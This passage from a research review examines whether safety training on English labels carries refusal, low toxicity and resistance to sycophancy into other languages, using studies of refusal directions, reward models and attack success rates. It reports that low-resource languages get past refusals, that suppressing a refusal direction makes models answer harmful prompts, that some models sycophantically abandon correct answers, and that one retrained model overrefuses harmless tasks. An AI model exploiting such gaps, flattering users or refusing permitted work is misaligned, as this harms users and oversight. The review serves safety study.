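| Fine-tuning, all ten languages | 52% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all ten languages | 63% | 66.8% | 78.0% |

English-only fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 43 points in English but only 4 points in the other high-resource languages. In French the rate rose from 70% to 76%. Differences this small may be noise, because the model gave a relevant answer to fewer than half of the prompts, but the contrast with English is too large to dismiss. Refusals rose from about 4% of all English prompts to about 26%, so the training clearly worked in English.

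The gains from translated labels look smaller when irrelevant answers are counted too. In the low-resource languages, fine-tuning made the model refuse more often, which lowered the share of relevant answers that were harmful. But the model also gave more relevant answers, so harmful answers stayed at about 20% of all answers.

Both this study and the toxicity study included Llama 2 7B, and the toxicity study's 17 languages included Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, so the base model and the choice of languages can't fully explain why toxicity reduction transferred so much better. The difference may come from the behavior itself or from the training method, since DPO explicitly makes bad answers less likely, while supervised fine-tuning only makes good ones more likely. The training data also differed. Neither study varied these factors one at a time or tested models with more than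 8 billion parameters.

### Is pre-training the bottleneck?

Shen and colleagues conclude that safety training didn't work in low-resource languages mainly because Llama 2 had seen too little text in them during pre-training. They have some good evidence for this. High- and low-resource languages had nearly equal rates of harmful responses before safety training, and a gap opened even when every language had the same translated examples, which a shortage of labels can't explain. Fine-tuning on Kamba translations alone didn't lower the rate in Kamba either, which was 74% before and 75% after.

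The reward model had the same problem. After training on all ten languages, it chose the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

However, bad translation could have produced all of these results. The same translation model supplied both the training data and the test prompts. If it translates poorly into Kamba, the better and worse answers in a translated pair may no longer differ in any way that a reward model could learn, even if the model had seen more Kamba text in pre-training.

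Shen and colleagues tested whether a lack of low-resource text in pre-training was the main obstacle by repeating the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pre-training. The result gives that explanation little support. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, but the low-resource languages should have improved more if lack of text were the main obstacle. A better test would add a large amount of text in the five languages concerned. Pre-training remains a plausible explanation, but this study doesn't establish it.

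Newer models have the problem too, though perhaps less severely. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained models on safety data in high-resource languages only, as a baseline for its own method. Qwen3-8B then had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.88% on a multilingual version of AdvBench and 23.39% on MultiJail. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, report average ASRs of 15.6% and 19.9% for the same model without this training. If the two papers tested in the same way, the training cut successful attacks by more than half on AdvBench but did not reduce them on MultiJail. The comparison is rough because the languages may differ.

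Refusal seems to depend partly on neurons shared across languages as well. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues identified a set of neurons, under 0.3% of those they examined, that support refusal in both English and another language. Languages that shared more of these neurons with English tended to have a lower attack success rate. Disabling the shared neurons made the models less safe in languages other than English, while disabling random neurons had little effect.

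Disabling all the refusal neurons that Zhang and colleagues found for each language raised the ASR roughly three to six times as much as disabling only those shared with English. (The larger figure is an average that includes English.) These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that these languages rely strictly on the shared neurons. Much of the mechanism for refusal may therefore be specific to a language, which would help explain why English labels have such a limited effect.

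### English reward models

Another approach is to train only the reward model on English judgements. It then scores answers in another language, such as Spanish, and the language model learns from those scores. English judgements can help even if the language model's behavior doesn't transfer, as long as the reward model scores good Spanish answers higher than bad ones.

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested cross-lingual transfer on summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the model without reward training in more than 70% of comparisons in the best case, where 50% would mean no improvement. English was usually one of the best languages for training the reward model.

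A reward model trained on a different language sometimes worked even better than one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that each reward model overrates certain words in its own language. A model writing in Spanish can learn to exploit the words a Spanish reward model overrates, but it rarely uses the words a German one overrates. Their evidence for this is thin, because word choice alone explained about as much of the variation in scores when reward models scored text in their own language (65%) as when they scored text in another (63%).

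In this study, unlike the toxicity study, neither the amount of pre-training text nor similarity between languages predicted transfer. But all six languages are fairly well resourced, so there may have been too little variation to detect a pattern.

Wu and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and dialogue, not safety. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) report safety results separately in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs, including pairs from two safety datasets, and others on machine translations of the same pairs. The table shows how often each reward model chose the better answer to safety questions in the target language.

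| Language | Llama 3.2 3B, translated pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, English pairs | Qwen 2.5 3B, translated pairs | Qwen 2.5 3B, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Italian | 88.5% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Korean | 80.9% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Chinese | 81.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

The English pairs worked better in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. Translation errors may explain some of this gap. Hong and colleagues instead suggest that training on English does the least damage to how the base model already represents other languages.

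English reward models still lose accuracy in other languages. Four existing judges that Hong and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, were about 15 to 21 points less accurate in Chinese than in English across all types of question. None of these results shows that an English reward model would work in Kamba or Hausa, where Shen and colleagues' reward model performed at about chance.

A good reward model also doesn't guarantee refusals. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the language model sometimes gives. If the language model never refuses in Hausa, even a perfect reward model has no Hausa refusals to reward.

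*CroCo* (2026), a more recent paper, also found gains in most languages from a reward model trained only on English, as long as the reward model's base model was multilingual. *CroCo* used the reward model to rank answers for DPO. The paper argues that DPO works well here because it only needs the reward model to put two answers in the same language in the right order. A reward model that scores every Korean answer too low can still rank Korean answers correctly.

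### English-only tuning for helpfulness

If DPO is the reason the reduction in toxicity transferred so well, it should also carry other behaviors across languages. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) provide a test in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They tuned Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, on 50,000 English prompts, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the tuned model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the tuned model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

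| Method | English | 22 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +18.5 | +2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | +9.0 | +7.3 |

DPO helped much more in English than in other languages, where it barely helped at all, so it doesn't guarantee strong transfer. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to other languages. The English figures come from only 200 prompts, so the ratios between gains in English and in other languages are uncertain. Dang and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of prompts over five languages, instead of English alone, raised the reinforcement-learning gain in languages outside the training data to 19.4 points.

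### Why sycophancy may transfer differently

These behaviors require different abilities. A model can write less toxic text just by avoiding certain outputs. To refuse a harmful request, it must recognise the harm in the prompt and then produce a particular kind of reply, and either step can fail in a language it handles poorly. Resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, often requires knowing the right answer, and preference training itself can encourage agreement.

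*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in six open models across 38 languages. Each prompt states an opinion and invites the model to agree. For example, a user planning to evade taxes asks whether taxation is basically theft. The researchers supplied both replies, one that agrees and one that doesn't, and checked which the model gave a higher average log-probability per token. The table gives the share of cases in which the reply that agrees scored higher.

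| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

In the study's own grouping, "low-resource" includes Hindi and Bengali, and "zero-shot" means Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia, which are almost absent from typical tuning data.

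Shah and colleagues interpret the rising rates as a failure of alignment. But a model that understood neither reply might favor each about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are not far from 50%. Supplying the replies avoids the problem of garbled output, but the model may still not understand them. Some models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain as guessing. Still, a model that knows little Khmer might favor one reply for a superficial reason, such as that it repeats more words from the prompt.

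The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about the same on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones (19.8 and 18.2 points in Qwen). Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on safety-critical topics, although the gaps would also be similar on every topic if the model understood the zero-shot languages poorly.

They trace the failures partly to tokenizers, which split words into tokens before a model reads them. Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages whose words split into more tokens. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts well, did about equally well in the high- and low-resource language groups. They call this causal evidence, but Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were also trained with a focus on Indian languages, so we can't attribute the effect to the tokenizer alone. The study also tested finished models without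 controlling the labels they were trained on, so it can't measure transfer from English.

Among well-resourced languages, sycophancy can be worst in English. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated sycophancy from lack of knowledge by asking factual questions in six languages, then challenging each answer without suggesting another. Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 63–64% of its correct answers in English, depending on the question set, but only 10–25% in Japanese. It was also more accurate in English, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

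Qwen may have learned to give in from preference training concentrated in English, and this habit may have transferred only weakly to Japanese. If so, weak transfer made Qwen less sycophantic in Japanese, whereas weak transfer of refusal makes models less safe in other languages. But Qwen's training data are not known in enough detail to check this, and the pattern doesn't hold across models. Llama 3.1 8B gave in most often in Russian, while GPT-5.4 mini gave in much less often than Qwen or Llama, with only modest differences between languages. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), an earlier test of three commercial models, also found less sycophancy than in older models, but the rate still varied by language.

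## Why does refusal learned in English reach some languages and not others?

Refusal seems to reach a language when a harmful request in that language produces much the same signal inside the model as it does in English, and the signal is strong enough to trigger a refusal. The signal is usually strong enough in German or Dutch but often too weak in Yoruba, Amharic or Bashkir, although the model can still refuse in those languages when researchers strengthen it. This evidence comes from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Most of it covers open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outsiders can't examine the internal activity of commercial ones.

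### The refusal direction

A model processes a prompt in layers. The three models that most of these studies use (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) have between 28 and 42. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. An activation can be pictured as a point in space, and similar prompts produce points that are close together.

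Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless English prompts and took the difference between the average activations:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for the $i$-th of $n$ harmful prompts at one chosen layer and token, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average activation for harmless prompts at the same layer and token, and $r$ is the refusal direction. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, strengthening this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusal.

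Cosine similarity measures whether the directions from two languages, $a$ and $b$, point the same way:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It does not depend on length, which for a refusal direction is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt. Two languages can therefore have parallel refusal directions even if this distance is large in one and small in the other.

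How well the two groups of prompts separate also depends on how spread out each group is. Several studies measure this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its group and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{other}})}$$

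A harmful prompt that is 4 units from other harmful prompts and 5 from harmless ones scores 0.2. The average score over all prompts is near 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

### Parallel directions, poor separation

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* applied these measures to English and 13 other languages, using PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless English prompts and their machine translations. The refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. They were also nearly interchangeable, since suppressing the German, Chinese or Thai direction removed most refusals in every language where the model normally refused.

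The separation scores were less encouraging. The table shows them for five languages, along with the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
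| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

In all three models, harmful and harmless prompts were separated best in English. The paper concludes that the models share one response to harm across languages but often fail to tell the two kinds of prompt apart outside English.

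A model's refusal directions in two languages can be parallel even though it refuses far fewer harmful prompts in one of them. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5 along the refusal direction. In English, harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 0, each with a standard deviation of 2, so the model refuses 99% of the harmful prompts and under 1% of the harmless ones. In a second language, the direction is exactly parallel and the threshold and standard deviations are the same, but the averages are 4 and 1. The model therefore refuses only 31% of the harmful prompts.

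The paper's method of calculating the directions also makes them more likely to be parallel. Before averaging, the researchers discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. The directions therefore describe what happens when a Thai prompt triggers refusal, and give little information about the Thai prompts that don't.

The activations of harmful prompts that the models answered lay between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones, as expected from the example. In a test in six languages, shifting activations towards those of refused prompts made the models refuse at least 75% of the harmful prompts they had previously answered.

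The separation scores fit this explanation less well. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores higher than German, even though both models complied far more often in Yoruba. The paper attributes this to Yoruba's harmful prompts being tightly bunched, which raises the score even when they lie close to the harmless ones. Japanese and Russian have almost identical scores in Qwen (0.238 and 0.240), but Qwen complied with 22.2% of the Japanese prompts and 9.6% of the Russian ones, so something other than separation must also affect refusal.

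### A weak signal or a shifted one?

Aziz and colleagues propose that the model represents harm in low-resource languages, but that the scores of all prompts shift down, so harmful ones no longer reach the level that triggers refusal. In the invented example, harmful prompts would then average 4 and harmless ones −6.

| Invented case | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Harmful prompts refused | AUC | Best possible accuracy |
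|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0 | 99% | 1.00 | 99% |
| Weak separation | 4 | 1 | 31% | 0.86 | 77% |
| Shifted scores | 4 | −6 | 31% | 1.00 | 99% |

The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the share of prompts that would be classified correctly using the best threshold for that language. A user would see the same 31% refusal rate in both lower rows, but moving the threshold would fix only the shifted case.

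To see which case applies, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages. The AUC along this direction was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average. Strengthening the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more strengthening than high-resource ones.

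This shows that the models have some information about harm in these languages, but the separation may still be weak, because weak separation produces an AUC of 0.86 in the example. PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts also come from different collections, so a score could separate them by topic or style instead of harm. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used harmful and harmless prompts matched in structure and length. Harm could still be detected from the activations in most languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu detection fell close to chance in the later layers.

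Both problems probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model. In another causal test, Aziz and colleagues strengthened the direction only for prompts that a simple classifier of the model's activations marked as harmful. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse. For Qwen, it had caught 68% of them, but the model answered those even with the direction strengthened. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. The paper's title calls these "action failures, not representation failures", which describes Qwen better than Gemma.

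Refusal rates also varied greatly between models of similar size. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts the model refused, then the share of harmless prompts it refused.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Japanese | 80.8% / 0.8% | 89.7% / 2.4% | 57.0% / 0.6% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
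| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

Gemma refused 86% of the harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen only 23%, so a language's resource level alone does not determine whether refusal transfers to it. Qwen refused more of the harmful prompts in Yoruba (43.5%) than in Swahili, but it refused harmless Yoruba prompts almost as often, so few of those refusals can be reactions to harm.

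The rates are approximate. The automatic judge disagreed with human annotators on 45 of 600 answers, and in 32 of those it wrongly counted the answer as a refusal. This may partly explain why Gemma fails to refuse in Yoruba 33% of the time here but 57% of the time in the 14-language study.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the original 14. Ivanova later added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the analysis on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The last column of the table below shows compliance after Ivanova strengthened the English refusal direction.

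| Language | Compliance | Separation score (95% interval) | Compliance, English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 (0.345–0.377) | |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 (0.155–0.195) | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 (0.045–0.061) | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 (0.061–0.082) | 43% |

Separation follows compliance much more closely here than in the 14-language study. The one exception is the order of Bashkir and Tajik, whose intervals touch. But the directions were not parallel in all the languages. Belarusian's direction was closely aligned with the English one, while those of Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik diverged from it. At the layer where the English signal was most useful, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English direction, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01.

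The Bashkir signal resembled the English signal from layer 30, but at later layers (about 35 to 40), and the Tajik signal resembled it at earlier ones (about 20 to 25). The model may therefore form some signal of harm in these languages at a depth where it does little to trigger refusal. The resemblance could also be weaker than it looks, because a search over many layers and token positions will find some similarity by chance.

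Strengthening the English direction made the model refuse more than half of the Bashkir and Tajik prompts. Part of the refusal mechanism must therefore work in these languages, even though harmful prompts rarely trigger it. The effect may have been incomplete because the English signal is poorly connected to answers in Bashkir and Tajik, or because the direction wasn't strengthened enough, as low-resource languages needed more strengthening in Aziz and colleagues' tests. The test also doesn't show that the model recognised any harm, since the same kind of strengthening makes models refuse harmless requests.

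The directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik captured refusal poorly. Suppressing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 72.2%, whereas suppressing a true refusal direction should have raised it. This is unsurprising, because the model refuses so few Bashkir prompts that there are few refusals to average. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language tested. That seems too strong for Tajik. Suppressing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, so it evidently shares something with whatever controls refusal in Belarusian.

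These results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three target languages, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Confidence in the translations is lowest for Bashkir. Compliance is a looser measure than ASR, so the 92% compliance rate for Tajik does not mean that Tajik speakers would get harmful help 92% of the time.

### How much of the English signal remains?

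*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied Twi (spoken in Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, pairs literal translations of harmful questions with localized prompts. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and then rewrote them to suit local usage and culture.

Their main measure is the percentage of the English refusal direction that a language retains:

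$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100$$

Here $r_{\ell}$ is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in language $\ell$. The measure is 100% if $r_{\ell}$ matches the English difference and 0% if the two are perpendicular. Unlike cosine similarity, it also falls when $r_{\ell}$ is shorter. The table gives the results at layer 16, for literal prompts first and then localized ones.

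| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model kept less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which kept 27%. Swahili's cosine similarity to English there was 0.46, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was about 59% as long as in English.

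Several of the values are negative, which means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results for the same Llama and Qwen models, where harmful prompts in Amharic and Swahili scored higher than harmless ones much more often than chance. The two studies used different layers and prompts, but the choice of harmless prompts may matter most. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a different dataset for English than for the African languages, and the Twi ones came from a collection of translated sentences. Subtracting the harmless prompts' average removes the effect of language but adds any difference in topic and style. Mismatched harmless prompts may therefore explain some of the missing English signal.

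The same issue affects the comparison between literal and localized prompts. Their directions were nearly identical within each language, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, which suggests that local wording is not the main reason for the lost signal. But both directions were computed by subtracting the same set of harmless prompts. If those prompts are unusual, both directions will mostly reflect that, and they will look similar even if the model treats the two sets of harmful prompts very differently.

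Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't test whether changing the signal changes the answers. They also estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase. The estimates averaged about 1% and were highest in Hausa, at nearly 4%, although Hausa kept almost none of the English signal in any of the three models. There is no English figure for comparison, and the estimate misses refusals in unusual wording or in the wrong language.

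It is also unclear how much the models understood. The paper presents one of Mistral's Swahili answers as a case where the model clearly understood a harmful request and complied, but the native speakers noted only a "limited understanding" of the prompt in that example. Tokenizers also break Amharic script into many small pieces, which may distort the activations before any safety behavior occurs.

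### Where in the network languages share safety features

A single direction summarises a whole activation, so it can hide a lot of detail. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke activations down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They examined every layer of Llama, Qwen and Gemma in eight languages: English, German, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one, and counted how many of these features each pair of languages shared.

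The early layers contained almost no information about safety, and the late layers, close to where the model chooses its words, contained the most. But in Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers. Researchers have often found that middle layers represent meaning in a way that depends less on language, so a shared concept of harm might form there and become more language-specific in later layers. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its sharing peaked in the late layers.

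English shared the fewest features with other languages. The overlap score is the number of features on both languages' lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two, so two lists of five with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11. In the late layers, English never scored above 0.13 with another language in any model. Vietnamese and Indonesian reached 0.60 in Qwen, which means they had three or four of their five features in common.

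This and the finding that the English refusal direction works in many languages could both be true, because they rest on different measures. Five features are a small part of an activation, and two languages could use different features that add up to a similar direction. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's features also predict whether the answer will be harmful, whereas the refusal direction is based on whether the prompt is harmful.

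One study reaches conflicting conclusions about which part of refusal transfers. It reports that in Llama's late layers, features for harmless answers, which include refusals, are shared more widely across languages than features for harmful answers. Elsewhere it argues that refusal is harder to transfer than harm detection because refusal features are more language-specific. The study therefore can't establish whether recognizing harm or responding to it transfers less well, and it included no language with as little data as Yoruba or Twi.

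Safety features can also overlap with the features that control the language of the answer. Suppressing features linked to harmful answers in Hindi made all three models give fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their output in Hindi. Gemma, whose safety and language features were mostly separate, kept answering in Hindi.

### Judging the two expectations

Contrary to the pessimistic expectation, safety training does not simply teach a model to react to English wording. The English refusal direction also controls refusal in Russian and Thai, which share no script with English. The neurons shared between languages that affect toxicity and refusal also support this conclusion.

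A model can evidently understand a harmful request well enough to answer it without the request producing a strong enough signal to trigger refusal. Llama refused 57% of harmful prompts in Japanese and 81% in Polish, although plenty of Japanese text exists and there is little reason to think Llama understands Japanese much worse than Polish. The optimistic expectation that refusal holds wherever the model understands the request is therefore too simple, though it is closer to the evidence.

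A mixture of explanations fits best. Well-resourced languages largely share one response to harm, but how often a prompt triggers it depends on both the language and the model. In languages such as Bashkir and Tajik, the response is still partly there, but the signal is so weak or so differently placed that the English training has little effect.

English labels didn't necessarily create a shared response, because developers may have trained refusal in several languages at once. Llama allows a rough check because its reported safety tuning covered German, French, Italian, Spanish and Thai, among others, but not Dutch or Russian. In the 14-language study, it complied with 3.0% of harmful prompts in Dutch and 3.8% in Russian, close to the 3.5% in German and well below the 10.0% in Thai. If the reported list is complete, refusal did carry over to Dutch and Russian, though it may have come from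 German or another tuned language as well as from English. To separate these sources, researchers would need to train a model with safety labels only in English and measure its refusal directions before and after training.

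## Do larger models carry English safety labels over better than small ones?

There is no good evidence that larger models carry English safety labels over better. Among released models, the larger one in a family usually gives fewer harmful answers outside English. But developers rarely disclose which languages their safety data covered, so the improvement may not come from English labels. The closest thing to a direct test compared two sizes of Llama retrained on English labels alone, and the larger model did worse in lower-resource languages. That test has too many complications to settle the question.

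### Why size might help or hurt

The case for size draws on weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on the often mistaken labels of weaker ones. The strong models usually ended up more accurate than the models that had labelled their data. To measure how much better they did, Burns and colleagues calculated the share of a gap that the strong model recovered:

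$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on correct labels, the gap between them is 20 points. A strong model that reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered 15 of those points, or 75% of the gap. Larger models tended to recover more of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but they recovered only about a tenth of it when predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer. Safety labels are judgements of much the same kind.

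A strong model presumably does well on poor labels because it already has a good concept of the task, and the labels only need to identify it. The same reasoning could apply to English-only labels, although they are incomplete rather than wrong. A larger model may represent a harmful request in Latvian much as it does in English, in which case English labels would be enough. Larger models also tend to represent more languages well.

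However, the same competence lets a model answer harmful prompts usefully in more languages. Suppose a small model understands 30% of the harmful prompts in some language and refuses half of those, so its ASR is 15%. A larger model understands 90% and refuses 80% of those, so its ASR is 18%. Refusal has transferred much better in the larger model, yet it gives more harmful answers.

### Llama at 8 and 70 billion parameters

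*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents RefusEU, a dataset in twelve European languages. It classes English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Language models wrote the harmful prompts separately in each language, so the prompts match in topic but not in wording. Comparing two models' Slovenian scores is therefore more reliable than comparing one model's Slovenian and English scores.

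Each training item pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal, marked as better, and a harmful answer, marked as worse. Each language has 2,889 training items and 1,400 test prompts. Two safety classifiers judged the models' answers, and GPT-4o-mini decided when they disagreed.

The researchers wanted to see refusal develop from a low starting point, so they used versions of Llama 8B and 70B that a third party had altered to refuse very little. They retrained each with DPO on different sets of languages. The table gives the average ASR in the six lower-resource languages.

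| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's released model | 18.49% | 4.42% |
| Altered model, before retraining | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| Retrained on English only | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Retrained on the six high-resource languages | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| Retrained on all twelve languages | 5.98% | 0.77% |

The larger of Meta's released models is much safer in these languages. An appendix lists somewhat different rates for the released models, averaging 21.5% and 5.3%, but the larger is still safer. After retraining on English labels alone, or on the six high-resource languages, the smaller model is safer. Neither training set includes any of the languages in the table.

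A recalculation in the style of Burns and colleagues shows how much of the twelve-language improvement English labels achieve alone:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after English only}}{\text{ASR before} - \text{ASR after all twelve}}$$

This is about 105% for the 8B model (55.70/53.01) and about 88% for the 70B model (59.63/67.92). The paper does not report these percentages. By this measure, English labels accounted for most of the safety improvement at both sizes, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that safety training doesn't reliably transfer from English. But the remaining 12% for the 70B model matters in practice, because the version trained only on English labels gave nearly twelve times as many harmful answers as the version trained on twelve languages.

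The larger model learned the English labels very well. Its English ASR fell from 81.14% to 0.05%, compared with 0.94% for the 8B model. It was also slightly safer than the 8B model in the other five high-resource languages, averaging 1.4% against 1.9%. It was less safe in all six lower-resource languages, with the largest gaps in Slovenian (19.80% against 2.09%) and Slovak (13.54% against 3.63%). In the other four, it averaged 5.3% against 3.5%.

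### How far to trust the reversal

The 8B model's low ASR may be largely due to answering in the wrong language. After English-only training, it answered prompts in lower-resource languages in the language of the prompt only about half the time. Its other answers were presumably in English, the language of every refusal in its training data. The 70B model answered in the right language more than 99% of the time.

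If every wrong-language answer from the 8B model was harmless, the harmful rate among its right-language answers would be its ASR in each language divided by the share of answers in that language. This is an upper bound. For Slovak, it is 3.63%/0.234, or 15.5%. The average over the six languages would be 7.7%, much closer to the 70B model's 9.1%, and the 8B model would have a higher rate than the 70B model in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Latvian.

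A refusal in English still prevents harm, and a model that gives one may well have recognised a harmful request in Slovak. But the 8B model may also have learned to refuse too much. RefusEU's training data has no harmless prompts, so a model could fit it by refusing everything. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal directly, but they gave each model 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text, and had another model score the results for correctness from 1 to 5. After English-only training, the 8B model averaged 1.14 in the lower-resource languages, while the 70B model averaged 3.48.

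An unnecessary refusal, an answer in English or a clumsy attempt could all get a low score. The 8B model seems to have kept its knowledge, because its accuracy on multiple-choice questions in Polish, Czech and Lithuanian barely changed. The correctness scores are approximate, since many values are identical in the paper's correctness and fluency tables, which suggests copying errors. Even so, a model that does so badly on harmless tasks is a poor example of successful transfer.

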